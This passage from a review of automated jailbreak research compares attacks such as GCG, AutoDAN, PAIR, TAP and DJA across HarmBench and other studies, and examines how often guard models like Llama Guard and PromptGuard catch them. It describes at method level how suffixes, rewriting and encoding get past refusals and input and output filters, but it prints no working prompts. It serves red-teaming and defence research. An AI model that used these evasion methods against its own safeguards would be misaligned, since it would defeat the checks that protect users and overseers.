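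The search drifts toward milder questions because the target is more likely to answer them. Mehrotra and colleagues found that most of the prompts PAIR's attacker model produced were off-topic, meaning they no longer asked for the same thing as the original question. They also found that when an off-topic prompt stayed in the attacker model's history, the next prompt was more likely to be off-topic too. TAP's check removes many of these prompts before they reach the target, but it relies on another language model to judge whether two questions ask for the same thing.

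AutoDAN and AdvPrompter keep the words of the request, but this only partly prevents its meaning from drifting. Paulus and colleagues describe a request to teach people to bully others online, to which their model added a suffix about recognising abusive phrases. The target agreed to help, then explained how to identify and prevent bullying. Their default check looks for refusal phrases, so it recorded a successful attack. The training loss rewards an agreeing opening, so it does little to prevent this kind of drift.

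Rewording can also fail when the prompt still asks for the right thing but the target can't follow it. Hong and colleagues found that this sometimes explains a low success rate, which is easily mistaken for a sign of better safety training. Their results also depended on which model did the rewriting. A success rate for PAIR or TAP therefore applies to a specific pair of rewriting model and target. Published figures for PAIR already come from different rewriting models. Chao and colleagues mainly used Mixtral, while Mehrotra and colleagues used Vicuna-13B.

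### Fluency, cost and variety

Rewritten prompts are far more fluent than GCG's suffixes, though the measured gap varies between papers. On Vicuna-7B, Liu and colleagues report an average perplexity of 46 for AutoDAN and 1,532 for GCG, while Paulus and colleagues report 12 for AdvPrompter and about 91,000 for GCG. Liu and colleagues computed perplexity with GPT-2, an older and smaller language model. Paulus and colleagues used Llama-2-7B and scored only the suffix, given the request before it, so the 46 and the 12 are not comparable. Either gap is wide enough for a simple filter to tell the two kinds of prompt apart. In Liu and colleagues' test, a perplexity threshold cut GCG's success on Llama-2 from 45% to zero and left AutoDAN's unchanged.

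Fluency is harder to maintain against a more resistant target. AdvPrompter's perplexity was 12 on Vicuna-7B and 87 on Llama-2. On Llama-2, it succeeded on only 8% of test requests with ten tries each. A version first trained on suffixes found against another model reached 46%, but its perplexity rose to 159.

Efficiency is harder to compare because the papers count different things. Chao and colleagues report an average of 10 queries per successful PAIR attack on Vicuna-13B and 256,000 for GCG. But a GCG query evaluates the loss once without generating text, while a PAIR query makes the target write 150 tokens and also requires running the attacker model and the judge. *All in How You Ask for It* (2024), which proposes a rival method, reports that PAIR's prompts are unusually long and that its stored history of attempts uses many more tokens. Even so, PAIR takes about 34 seconds and costs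 under three cents per success on Vicuna.

TAP usually needs fewer queries to the target than PAIR. On GPT-4o it averaged 16 queries to PAIR's 40, but on Claude 3 Opus it averaged 116 to PAIR's 55 while succeeding much more often. These averages include failed attacks, unlike those in the PAIR paper. Mehrotra and colleagues put TAP's total cost on the closed models at under three dollars per request, with GPT-4 as the evaluator.

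AutoDAN doesn't use gradients, but this saves it little time. On the same graphics processor, it took about 12 minutes per request and GCG took about 15. AdvPrompter needs one or two seconds per prompt, but it first needs about 16 hours of training on two processors for a target model with 7 billion parameters. If a conventional search takes 20 minutes per prompt, the low end of the range that Paulus and colleagues give, AdvPrompter takes less elapsed time overall only when an attacker needs more than about 50 prompts.

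Prompts that take little compute to generate make repeated attempts practical, provided the attempts differ. On Vicuna-7B, AdvPrompter succeeded on 33% of test requests with one suffix and 88% with ten. A Llama-2 model not trained for the attack also succeeded more often when it wrote more suffixes, which suggests that variety alone accounts for some of the gain.

AutoDAN's prompts vary less because they derive from the same handwritten text. Chu and colleagues found that attacks built on handwritten text produce similar prompts, which defences can learn to block, while PAIR and TAP produce more diverse and natural ones. The shared framing also helps the attacker because it carries over from one request to another. When Liu and colleagues reused each prompt on the next 20 requests in the list, AutoDAN's prompts worked 81% of the time on Vicuna and GCG's worked 31% of the time.

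Running more PAIR conversations in parallel also adds less variety than their number implies. Mehrotra and colleagues noticed that many of the opening prompts followed nearly identical strategies, probably because every conversation starts from the same instructions and an empty history.

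## How do success rates change with the target model and the set of requests?

Published success rates for the same attack on the same model vary too much between papers to show which models are harder to attack. Grid studies, in which one team runs many attacks on many models with the same requests and judge, are more useful. All rates below are for undefended models.

### The HarmBench grid

Mazeika and colleagues released HarmBench in 2024 with results for 18 attacks and 33 models, including 21 open text models. Each model generated up to 512 tokens, and a classifier decided whether the answer was a clear attempt at the requested behaviour. Mazeika and colleagues counted attempts that did not work, such as malware with bugs, to separate whether a model complies from how competent it is.

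The table shows success rates on the 200 standard requests. "Direct request" means the request in its original wording, with no attack. Zephyr and Orca 2 are open models that their developers tuned mainly for helpfulness and reasoning. Mazeika and colleagues trained R2D2 to resist GCG.

| Target model | Direct request | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR | TAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0% | 34.5% | 0.5% | 7.5% | 5.5% |
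| Qwen 14B | 9.5% | 83.5% | 64.5% | 51.5% | 57.0% |
| Vicuna 7B | 21.5% | 90.0% | 89.5% | 65.5% | 67.3% |
| Orca 2 7B | 41.0% | 56.0% | 97.5% | 69.5% | 74.5% |
| Zephyr 7B | 83.0% | 90.5% | 97.5% | 70.0% | 83.0% |
| R2D2 7B | 1.0% | 0.0% | 10.5% | 57.5% | 76.5% |

The most successful attack varies across the 21 open models. It is AutoDAN on 11 models, GCG on eight, TAP on R2D2, and prompts that TAP had built against GPT-4 on Qwen 72B. Mazeika and colleagues did not run GCG on Qwen 72B. GCG and AutoDAN have almost the same average success rate, 69% and 68%, although AutoDAN almost never works on Llama 2 7B.

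Zephyr complied with 83% of the requests when asked directly and 70% when PAIR rewrote them, so PAIR lowered the success rate by 13 points. Without the direct-request column, the 70% might look like the result of a strong attack.

Other comparisons rank the attacks differently. In the master's thesis *Demystifying LLM Attacks And Defense*, Xu (2024) tested nine attacks on Vicuna, Llama and GPT-3.5 Turbo with 60 questions and found white-box attacks generally less effective than reusable jailbreak templates. In HarmBench, by contrast, GCG had a 90% success rate on Vicuna 7B, while a set of human-written templates had 47.5%. Hong and colleagues more recently tested 20 attacks on 11 models, using 100 harmful requests and three automated judges. They warn that leaving out a single method could reverse which category of attack looked stronger.

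### Forty models, all at 100%

*Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* (DJA) covers more recent models, 40 from 12 families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. DJA succeeded against every model on all 100 requests drawn at random from AdvBench. In each round, the attack samples the target's own answers to the current prompt and picks one that is harmful and on topic. It then adjusts the suffix to make the start of that answer more likely. It samples more answers when none is suitable and lengthens the suffix when progress stalls.

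That result is less informative than it looks, because the large evaluation did not limit the number of rounds. The search scored a new answer in each round and stopped at the first success, so even a small chance of success per round makes eventual success nearly certain if the search can continue indefinitely.

The same kind of score also guided the search and decided whether it had worked. GPT-4o marked each answer from 0 to 1 for harmfulness (H), relevance (R), usefulness (U), non-refusal (A) and coherence (C), and an answer counted as a success if

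0.4H + 0.15(R + U + A + C) ≥ 0.6.

DJA's developers intended only harmful, substantive answers to pass. But an answer with full marks on the last four criteria scores exactly 0.6 even if its harmfulness score is zero. The developers report that manual spot checks agreed with the score, but they don't say how many answers they checked.

Since every model ends at 100%, the only useful comparison is how many rounds each one took. The average over all models was 13.7 rounds, and the spread was wide:

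| Target model | Mean rounds | Median rounds | Most rounds for one request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6 | 1 | 6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 1.9 | 1 | 23 |
| Vicuna 7B | 3.2 | 2 | 36 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 4.5 | 1 | 316 |
| Llama 2 13B | 33.9 | 13 | 198 |
| Gemma 7B | 55.4 | 26 | 250 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 65.0 | 31 | 402 |

GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, took the most effort to break. Surprisingly, DJA needed fewer rounds to break Llama 3 8B than Vicuna, although ordinary GCG did far worse against Llama 3 in Geisler and colleagues' tests. Llama 3 probably seemed stronger against GCG partly because it was unlikely to begin its responses with GCG's standard opening, which DJA does not require. A model's apparent robustness therefore depends on the attack as well as on the model's training.

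A smaller comparison capped every attack at 300 optimisation steps:

| Attack | Llama 3 8B | Vicuna 7B | Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 42% | 27% | 19% | 22% |
| I-GCG | 15% | 89% | 47% | 62% |
| COLD-Attack | 35% | 51% | 13% | 89% |
| AdvPrefix | 25% | 33% | 21% | 37% |
| REINFORCE | 27% | 54% | 64% | 65% |
| DJA | 100% | 98% | 98% | 99% |

Of the five earlier attacks, a different one has the highest success rate on each model. DJA beats all five on every model, which would make it an exception to the rule that no attack is best everywhere, but the comparison favours it. DJA's search used the same criteria that decided the result, while the earlier attacks' searches did not. The comparison also capped only optimisation steps, without counting the 30 to 100 answers that DJA samples and scores in each round. Still, DJA took 3.7 hours in total on Llama 3 and GCG took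 16.1, so extra computing time does not explain DJA's lead over GCG on that model. A fair test would need a different team and a judge that no attack had used.

### Why some models resist

Refusal training is the best-supported explanation for the differences between target models. Llama 2 7B and the version of Vicuna 7B in HarmBench started from the same weights, so later training must account for most of the difference in how often attacks on them succeed. Meta put its chat model through several rounds of manual red teaming, while Vicuna's developers fine-tuned theirs on conversations with other chatbots. GCG succeeded on 34.5% of standard requests with Llama 2 and 90% with Vicuna, while AutoDAN succeeded on 0.5% and 89.5%, respectively.

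R2D2 shows how narrow the protection from training against GCG can be. Mazeika and colleagues kept optimising a pool of GCG prompts against the model as it trained. The training made the agreeing openings that GCG aims for less likely and a fixed refusal more likely, and it included ordinary conversations to keep the model useful. GCG then failed on all 200 standard requests. TAP, which looks for harmful replies instead of a particular opening, still succeeded on 76.5%, only 6.5 points less than on Zephyr, the closest comparison without this training. GCG also succeeded on 21% of requests that came with a passage of context.

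The DJA paper likewise argues that difficulty depends more on a model's training than on its size, citing two versions of MiMo-7B, an open model from Xiaomi. The base version took 5.3 rounds on average, and the version with further reinforcement learning took 16.9. But a single request took 926 rounds and accounts for more than half of the second average. Without the hardest request for each version, the averages fall to about 3.4 and 7.7, so the further-trained version is still harder to attack, but by a smaller margin.

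#### Model size

Mazeika and colleagues found no correlation between model size and robustness within model families, for sizes from 7 to 70 billion parameters. GCG's success rates on standard requests were 34.5% on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, 28% on the 13-billion version and 36% on the 70-billion version.

DJA's results on model size were more mixed. In Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, the mean number of rounds an attack took rose at every step, from 2.0 for the model with 0.5 billion parameters to 55.6 for the one with 32 billion. IBM's Granite models also became harder to attack with size. Among the Llama 3 models, however, the 8-billion versions were easier to attack than the versions with 1 and 3 billion, and in Mistral's family the 12-billion model was the easiest of three. HarmBench included no models as small as the smallest Qwen2.5 and measured success instead of rounds, so the two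 studies do not directly contradict each other. Neither study supports predicting robustness from size alone. Among DJA's eleven targets with about 7 or 8 billion parameters, the mean ranged from 1.6 to 55 rounds.

#### Chat template and system prompt

Chat software formats a user's message with a chat template, which adds special tokens to mark where each speaker's turn begins and ends. It may also put a system prompt before the message. Xu found that the presence of special tokens in the input could significantly change an attack's success rate. Two laboratories can therefore test the same model with the same requests and get different success rates if they format the input differently.

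The effect of a system prompt seems to vary a lot. AutoDAN's success rate on Llama 2 7B was 61% in the original paper by Liu and colleagues and 0.5% in HarmBench. Liu and colleagues tested without a system prompt, which is an obvious possible reason for the gap. But their requests and their test of success also differed from HarmBench's, so these two figures don't show how much the prompt contributed.

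*A Single Suffix to Break Them All* (Zhe, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a more controlled test. The test added a system prompt reminding the model to behave responsibly and kept the same attack prompts, which had been built without that reminder. The success rate fell only modestly, from 65.8% to 61.6% on models derived from Llama 2 7B and from 77.6% to 68.4% on models derived from Qwen 7B.

#### Optimisation budget

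The number of steps matters most for the hard requests. On 30 of DJA's 40 targets, at least one request needed more than 30 rounds, or 300 optimisation steps. A study that stopped at 300 steps would count those requests as failures and overstate the model's robustness to an attacker who runs more steps.

A low step cap also penalises some attacks more than others. AdvPrefix normally runs for 1,000 steps and COLD-Attack for 2,000, but DJA's developers capped both at 300. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, AdvPrefix's openings greatly improved GCG on Llama 3, but under the cap AdvPrefix scored 25% and plain GCG scored 42%. The shorter search may explain part of that reversal, but the requests and the judge also differed.

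### What the requests contribute

The request set can move a score as much as a change of attack. Repetition is the simplest problem. Mazeika and colleagues removed duplicates from several request sets, partly by hand, and counted only 58 distinct behaviours among AdvBench's 520 entries. The repetition makes results look more precise than they are. For a success rate p measured on n independent requests, the standard error is

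√(p(1 − p)/n).

At a success rate of 50%, 520 independent requests give a 95% margin of about 4 points either way. If all versions of a behaviour succeeded or failed together and each behaviour had equally many versions, the effective number of requests would be 58 and the margin about 13 points. The actual margin is between the two, because rewording a request sometimes changes the outcome. Many reported differences between attacks on AdvBench are smaller than 13 points.

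Sets also differ in how many requests the model would answer anyway. HarmBench allows a clean comparison, because its standard requests and its contextual ones, which come with a passage of background, went through the same attacks and nearly the same judging. Here are the results with and without an attack:

| Target model and attack | Standard, direct | Standard, attacked | Contextual, direct | Contextual, attacked |
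|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, GCG | 0.0% | 34.5% | 3.0% | 58.0% |
| Vicuna 7B, GCG | 21.5% | 90.0% | 52.0% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023), TAP | 10.0% | 43.7% | 52.0% | 71.7% |

TAP raised GPT-4's compliance by about 34 points on the standard requests but only 20 on the contextual ones. Its success rate was still 28 points higher on the contextual requests because GPT-4 already complied with 52% of them when asked directly. Llama 2 refused almost all the contextual requests without an attack, so GCG's higher success rate on them means the attack was more effective there.

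Mazeika and colleagues worry about the contextual results because these requests are harder to satisfy by other means. One of them spent ten minutes searching the web for each of 20 requests from several sets. The searches satisfied half of the sampled AdvBench requests and none of the contextual ones. The test was small, but it suggests that a success on AdvBench often gives an attacker little that they could not find with a search engine.

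Success rates also depend on the mix of request types. HarmBench's full text set is half standard, a quarter contextual and a quarter copyright requests. GCG scores 32.5% on Llama 2 7B and 65.5% on Vicuna 7B over the whole set. Leaving out the copyright requests would raise those scores to 42.3% and 86.7%. Copyright rates are low because the answer must reproduce the protected text, whereas a clear attempt is enough for other requests. A small model that complies with a copyright request may still fail because it hasn't memorized the text.

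The order of difficulty among request categories also varies by model. Excluding copyright, misinformation was the easiest category to elicit from Llama 2 and the GPT models, while chemical and biological weapons and drugs was the easiest for the open models Baichuan 2 and Starling. A set with more misinformation requests would therefore make Llama 2 look weaker relative to Baichuan 2.

In a sample of requests that isn't divided into categories, such as the one in *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack*, a few requests account for most of the attack rounds. The median number of rounds was below ten for 31 of the 40 models, even where the hardest request took hundreds. Replacing a handful of hard requests with easy ones would sharply lower a model's average number of rounds.

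Changing the set of requests does not always change the success rate much. In the DJA paper's tests, REINFORCE averaged 52.5% success on AdvBench and 48.3% on HarmBench, with the same four models and the same budget. These averages can hide larger differences on individual models.

### Transfer between target models

Zou and colleagues presented GCG's suffixes in 2023 as "universal and transferable". Mazeika and colleagues tested this by optimising suffixes on two Llama 2 models and two Vicuna models together, then sending them to other targets. These are the results on standard requests:

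| Target model | Direct request | Transferred GCG suffix |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 46.0% | 84.3% |
| Orca 2 7B | 41.0% | 82.4% |
| Qwen 7B | 7.0% | 48.4% |
| R2D2 7B | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (June 2023) | 16.5% | 45.6% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 10.0% | 14.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023) | 7.0% | 21.0% |

Transfer to weakly defended open models was large. On Orca 2 7B, the transferred suffixes succeeded more often than GCG run directly on that model, which reached 56%. On GPT-4, they added only four percentage points to the success rate of plain requests, and on contextual requests they lowered it from 52% to 47.5%. Chao and colleagues' prompts, built on Vicuna, also rarely worked on GPT-4. The early claim of transfer holds for only some targets, and it looks stronger when the transferred rate is reported without the direct-request rate.

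TAP's prompts transferred better to some models than to others. Mazeika and colleagues generated a set of prompts against GPT-4, with GPT-4 also serving as the judge, and reused them on other models. These prompts succeeded on 78.4% of standard requests on Vicuna 7B but only 4% on Llama 2 7B. Running TAP directly against Vicuna succeeded on 67.3%. The direct version used Mixtral as its judge to save money, so GPT-4 being the better judge may explain why the transferred prompts did better on Vicuna.

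#### Merged models

Zhe and colleagues studied transfer between close relatives. People who share open models often merge them, which means combining the weights of several fine-tuned versions without further training. If θ₀ is the starting model and θₖ is a version fine-tuned on task k, the change that fine-tuning made is Δₖ = θₖ − θ₀, and one common way to merge is

θ(α) = θ₀ + Σₖ αₖΔₖ,

where the numbers αₖ set how much of each change to include. An attacker may know the starting model but not which versions someone merged or in what proportions. Zhe and colleagues therefore look for a suffix s that works on the most resistant merge they can construct:

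min over s of max over α of L(x + s, θ(α)),

where x is the request and L is a loss computed from the model's internal activations. The search alternates between improving the suffix for the current merge and changing the proportions to make that suffix fail.

Researchers fine-tuned five versions of each of six starting models. They built the attack on merges of three versions and tested it on a merge of the other two, repeating this for all ten ways to split the five. Average success ranged from 61.3% on merges from Llama 2 13B to 89.1% on merges from DeepSeek 7B. Without an attack, the merged models refused nearly all the requests. Much of the success on Llama 2 7B depended on building the attack with the most resistant merging proportions. With random proportions, success fell from 65.8% to 32.4%.

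Zhe and colleagues used the older GCG attack to optimise suffixes jointly on Llama 2 7B and Vicuna 7B. These suffixes reached a 43.6% success rate on merges from Llama 2 7B, but only 0.4% to 17.4% on merges from the other five starting models. In a fairer comparison on three of the families, they gave the older attacks the same merged models as the new attack and a similar amount of computation. On the Qwen 7B family, the new attack reached 77.6%, compared with 61.7% for AutoDAN and 53.1% for GCG optimised on three merges at once. The paper reports the new attack's smallest lead in this comparison as 24 points, but its lead over AutoDAN on Qwen is about 16.

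It is less clear why the suffixes transfer. Zhe and colleagues attribute it to weaknesses that the merged models inherit from their shared starting model, and report that suffixes transferred much less well between model families. But the same suffixes succeeded only 27% to 51% of the time on ordinary fine-tuned versions of that starting model. Zhe and colleagues take the lower rates as evidence that merging creates the vulnerability, though suffixes optimised on merged models may also just work best on other merged models. Shared ancestry doesn't fully explain HarmBench's transfer results either, since suffixes optimised on Llama 2 and Vicuna worked about as well on Mistral, an unrelated model, as on Orca 2, which descends from Llama 2.

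### Before comparing two published rates

GCG's success rate on Vicuna 7B is 90% in HarmBench and 27% in DJA's capped comparison. The two tests differ in almost everything except the name of the attack and the model:

| | HarmBench | DJA's comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 200 standard behaviours | 100 entries sampled from AdvBench |
| Search per prompt | About 20 minutes on a model of this size | 300 steps |
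| Answer scored | Up to 512 tokens, always the most probable | Up to 256 tokens, chosen by random sampling |
| Success | A clear attempt at the behaviour | A weighted score for harm and quality |

The shorter search and the emphasis on quality would both tend to lower the second figure, but the 63 points can't be divided among the causes. Mazeika and colleagues found that even the length of the answer changed success rates by up to 30% when success was judged by searching for refusal phrases.

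Two attacks can be compared across studies only if the studies use the same chat template, system prompt, sample of requests and version of the target model. The studies must also count success over the same number of attempts and use equal search budgets, measured in a unit that covers all the work, including sampled answers and calls to other models. For rewriting attacks, the attacker model must be the same too. The judge and its input must also match, because Hong and colleagues found that HarmBench's judge could give different verdicts on the same answer when the description of the behaviour changed. To compare one attack across two models, a reader also needs each model's success rate for direct requests, because without it they cannot tell how much the attack added.

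## How many jailbreaks that work on a bare model get past a guard?

Xin and colleagues tested ten published attacks against six guards and found that far fewer jailbreaks get past a guard than the success rates on undefended models suggest. They merged five older collections, removed near-duplicates and kept 417 harmful requests, each paired with a benign request on the same topic. The targets were five open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, plus GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo, and GPT-4 judged the answers. The attacks had not been optimised against these guards. The ten attacks do not include GCG, so evidence on its suffixes has to come from other studies.

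Two of the guards, Llama Guard and OpenAI's moderation service, classify text by type of harm. PromptGuard, a small classifier from Meta, and InjecGuard look for signs of an attack. GradSafe screens only prompts. It compares the gradients they produce in Llama 2 with those of known unsafe prompts. For the sixth guard, Xin and colleagues asked o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI, whether a text described harmful behaviour.

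### Undefended success beside the pass rate

The table shows each attack's success rate on the undefended model and its pass rate, the share of prompts for which the guard flagged neither the prompt nor the answer. ReNeLLM rewrites a request and places it inside a harmless-looking task, CodeChameleon presents it as an encrypted coding exercise, and DeepInception wraps it in layers of fiction. "Random search" is the attack with a hand-tuned template that did well on Llama-2 in JailbreakBench. It is called adaptive because the attacker adjusts the template to the target model, not to the guard.

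| Target model | Attack | Undefended success | Passes OpenAI filter | Passes Llama Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | AutoDAN | 98% | 37% | 13% |
| Mistral 7B | TAP | 98% | 28% | 8% |
| Mistral 7B | Random search | 99% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | AutoDAN | 6% | 45% | 28% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | ReNeLLM | 56% | 39% | 6% |
| Vicuna 7B | CodeChameleon | 12% | 81% | 45% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | DeepInception | 0% | 27% | 12% |
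| GPT-4o | CodeChameleon | 71% | 41% | 13% |

The pass rate covers all 417 prompts, including those that the target refused. This makes little difference on Mistral, where AutoDAN almost always worked, so nearly all of the 13% of its prompts that got past Llama Guard must have produced harmful text. On Llama 3.1, 45% of AutoDAN's prompts got past the OpenAI filter, but only 6% drew a harmful answer even without a guard, so most of the prompts that passed did not produce one. DeepInception never worked on Qwen2.5, but 27% of its prompts still count as passes.

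Xin and colleagues found higher pass rates on the two Llama models. Their figures for AutoDAN and the OpenAI filter suggest that this is because the models refused more often, and a refusal passes the output check because it contains nothing to flag. The filter flagged slightly more prompts on Llama 3.1 than on Mistral (54% against 49%) but far fewer answers (2% against 47%). Xin and colleagues instead concluded that the jailbreaks that succeed on the Llama models are stealthier.

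Some entries in the published tables cannot be right. For PAIR on GPT-4 Turbo, the OpenAI filter is listed as catching 57% of prompts at the input and passing 50%. The Llama Guard entries for AutoDAN on Llama 3.1 are identical to those for another attack, DrAttack, at both stages. This looks like a copying error, so the 28% in the table is less reliable than the figures around it.

### Screening the prompt

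A guard's detection rate needs a baseline, just as an attack's success rate does. Xin and colleagues also ran the guards on the harmful requests in their original wording, which shows how much each attack changed the chance of detection at the input:

| Prompts | Flagged by OpenAI filter | Flagged by Llama Guard |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 77% | 96% |
| Random search, built on Mistral | 100% | 100% |
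| TAP, built on Mistral | 71% | 87% |
| AutoDAN, built on Mistral | 49% | 67% |
| CodeChameleon, sent to GPT-4o | 10% | 39% |

Random search made the requests easier to detect because its template, which works on the target model, also makes every prompt look like an attack. TAP's rewording reduced the guards' detection by only a few points. CodeChameleon hid most requests from both guards, as expected, since the harmful words no longer appear in readable form.

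Results vary widely for multi-turn attacks, which are spread over several messages. When Xin and colleagues tested Crescendo, which gradually escalates a conversation, on GPT-4o, Llama Guard flagged 95% of the inputs. Wang and colleagues tested another multi-turn attack, ActorAttack, and Llama Guard flagged only 3% of its inputs. The studies used different attacks and probably different versions of Llama Guard, so neither figure can be assumed to apply to multi-turn attacks in general.

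### Screening the answer

When a model decodes a disguised request and answers in plain language, an output guard has readable text to classify. On GPT-4o, the OpenAI filter flagged 59% of the answers to CodeChameleon's prompts, and Llama Guard flagged 85%. When each guard screened both prompts and answers, 41% of attempts got past the OpenAI filter and 13% got past Llama Guard. Screening only the prompts would have let through 90% and 61%, respectively.

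Output guards still miss many harmful answers. GPT-4 classified 98% of Mistral's answers under the AutoDAN attack as harmful, while the OpenAI filter flagged 47% of all the answers. Even if every flagged answer was harmful, the filter missed more than half of the harmful ones. By the same reasoning, Llama Guard, which flagged 81%, missed at least a sixth.

A high detection rate on answers can also include many that are not successful attacks. On Vicuna, o3 flagged 63% of the answers to CodeChameleon's prompts, but GPT-4 judged only 12% harmful, so at least half of all the answers were flagged without counting as successful attacks. Part of the reason may be that o3 checked whether a text described harmful behaviour, while GPT-4 also checked whether the answer carried out the request. An incomplete or muddled answer can describe harmful behaviour without carrying out the request.

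Checking answers instead of prompts makes ordinary users wait longer, because the guard can't start until the target model has finished. But it also causes fewer false alarms, because a harmless answer makes it easier to clear a question that sounds dangerous. Wang and colleagues tested WildGuard, an open moderation model, on benign requests from OR-Bench, which is used to measure over-refusal because its prompts sound toxic. WildGuard flagged more than 10% of the requests when it screened prompts and less than 5% when it screened answers.

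### False alarms

Detection rates mean little without the share of benign requests that the guard also blocks. Xin and colleagues measured both on requests in their original wording:

| Guard | Harmful requests flagged | Benign requests flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 96% | 6% |
| OpenAI filter | 77% | 5% |
| InjecGuard | 47% | 6% |
| GradSafe | 97% | 12% |
| o3 | 99% | 14% |
| PromptGuard | 100% | 100% |

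These benign requests deliberately touch on sensitive subjects. One asks for a tutorial on how bomb technology has evolved over recent decades, and another asks for a poem about the Holocaust. Most of the false alarms concerned physical harm, followed by privacy and sexual content.

Even a 6% false alarm rate can be a problem in a service where most users are harmless. If 1 in 100 requests is harmful, then out of 10,000 requests Llama Guard would catch 96 of the 100 harmful ones and block 594 of the 9,900 benign ones. Only about 14% of its alarms would be correct. The real share should be higher, because everyday requests are easier to classify than the ones in this test. But the 94% precision that Xin and colleagues report for Llama Guard depends on a test set in which half of the requests are harmful.

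The false alarms also weaken one of the paper's main conclusions, that at least one guard can detect nearly every attack. Xin and colleagues name PromptGuard and o3 as the guards that stop even the stealthier attacks. But PromptGuard stopped everything, including the benign requests, so its detections don't show that it can recognize an attack. The conclusion therefore depends on o3, which had low pass rates for most attacks but flagged 14% of the benign requests. o3 also cost roughly a cent per sample and took about seven seconds, compared with about 0.03 seconds for Llama Guard.

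### Why PromptGuard blocks everything in one study and little in another

*GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) reports a very different false alarm rate for PromptGuard. In its test, the same 86-million-parameter model flagged 0.6% of 1,000 benign prompts.

The benign prompts account for some of the difference. ChatGPT wrote those 1,000 prompts, and they are mostly everyday tasks such as asking a professor for more time on homework. No guard should struggle with that. But harder prompts alone cannot explain a rate of 100%. Wang and colleagues ran PromptGuard on OR-Bench, whose prompts sound toxic, and their results imply a false alarm rate of only about 2% or 3%. (They publish a rescaled score of 0.89, where 1 is the best guard in the comparison and 0 is the worst, which flagged 22.1% of the prompts. If the best guard flagged almost none, PromptGuard flagged about 0.11 × 22.1%,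 or 2.4%.)

The more likely cause is how Xin and colleagues used PromptGuard's output to decide which prompts to flag. PromptGuard gives each text three probabilities, for "benign", "injection" and "jailbreak". An injection is an instruction planted in third-party material, such as a web page the model reads. The researchers added the injection and jailbreak probabilities and flagged a prompt if the sum reached 0.99.

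Suppose an ordinary request scores 0.003 for benign, 0.995 for injection and 0.002 for jailbreak. This rule adds the injection and jailbreak scores to get 0.997, so it flags the request. A rule that used only the jailbreak score would let it through. An ordinary request is an instruction, so a detector of instructions in places where they don't belong may well give it a high injection score. That would help with screening web pages, but it makes the combined score useless for screening users' requests.

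Chang and colleagues say that they used the default settings, but not which label counted as an alarm. Their results suggest that only the jailbreak label did. PromptGuard caught every prompt from AutoDAN and from two well-known handwritten templates, but only about a third of PAIR's prompts and none of those encoded in Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits. If it had flagged all instructions, it would not have missed two thirds of PAIR's prompts.

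Results also differ between studies for DrAttack, which splits a request into innocent-looking parts. PromptGuard flagged all DrAttack prompts on every model in the tests by Xin and colleagues, but let 94% through in the test by Wang and colleagues.

JailbreakRadar (Chu et al.) reports that PromptGuard cut the success of the random-search attack from 87% to 0%. This seems to be a real detection of the attack's template, because the same guard cut TAP's success only from 65% to 59%. With the combined score, the guard would have blocked every prompt, so TAP's success would also have fallen to 0% and the random-search result would be meaningless. The random-search result is still only weak evidence of PromptGuard's value against attacks that write a new prompt each time.

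### How much success is left

Chu and colleagues recalculated each attack's success rate with a defence in place, which shows more directly than a pass rate how many working jailbreaks survive a guard. Their averages cover nine target models, except those for AutoDAN and GCG, which cover five open models. The last column combines eight defences, including several guards, a perplexity filter and a reminder to the target to behave responsibly.

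| Attack | No defence | OpenAI filter | Llama Guard | Llama Guard 3 | PromptGuard | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | 87% | 87% | 50% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| AutoDAN | 70% | 69% | 36% | 36% | 0% | 0% |
| GCG | 57% | 57% | 38% | 17% | 12% | 2% |
| PAIR | 64% | 63% | 46% | 33% | 56% | 16% |
| TAP | 65% | 65% | 50% | 38% | 59% | 19% |

The attacks that start from a handwritten template succeeded most often without a defence and least often against all eight defences together. PAIR and TAP succeeded less often without a defence but kept a larger share of their success against the eight. Chu and colleagues attribute this to the greater variety of PAIR's and TAP's prompts. GCG's suffixes share no template, but a perplexity filter alone cut GCG's success rate from 57% to 9%.

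That last result depends on the filter's threshold. Wang and colleagues set theirs at the highest perplexity of any plain harmful request in JailbreakBench, and 62% of GCG's prompts stayed below it.

The guards look much weaker here than in the tests by Xin and colleagues. More than half of TAP's successes got past Llama Guard 3, but only 8% of TAP's prompts on Mistral got past Llama Guard in the other study. The OpenAI filter removed almost nothing here, but it flagged 71% of TAP's prompts on Mistral in the other study. Both studies test popular attacks on popular models and get very different results, so neither settles the question.

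Differences in guard versions explain part of the gap. Xin and colleagues describe the original Llama Guard but link to Llama Guard 3, and the two performed very differently against random search in the table above. Xin and colleagues' zero pass rate for random search fits Llama Guard 3 better. The studies probably also called different versions of OpenAI's service. Chang and colleagues, who took most of their attack prompts from JailbreakRadar, found that OpenAI's filter caught 36% to 39% of TAP attacks, depending on the target.

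The choice of requests probably matters as much. Chu and colleagues assembled ten questions for each of 16 categories drawn from AI companies' usage policies, taking some from older collections and generating the rest. In six of the categories, including political activities, impersonation and failing to disclose the use of AI, the questions succeeded at least 78% of the time with no attack. These categories make up 60 of the 160 questions, or 37.5%. The guards may have passed many of these questions because their policies don't cover them. The success that AutoDAN, PAIR and TAP kept under Llama Guard 3 is close to 37.5%, which would fit this explanation, although random search fell well below it.

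#### When the target already refuses

Wang and colleagues report pass rates and end-to-end success for the same prompts, with Llama 3 8B as the target. They count an attack as successful only if GPT-4o gives the answer the top score for harm and detail. The table averages their results over six attacks that did not adjust to the guard: handwritten prompts from the internet, GCG, AutoDAN, DrAttack, requests in Bengali and ActorAttack. All the guards in the table screened only the input. GuardReasoner is a model that reasons step by step before it gives a verdict.

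| Input guard | Prompts that pass | End-to-end success |
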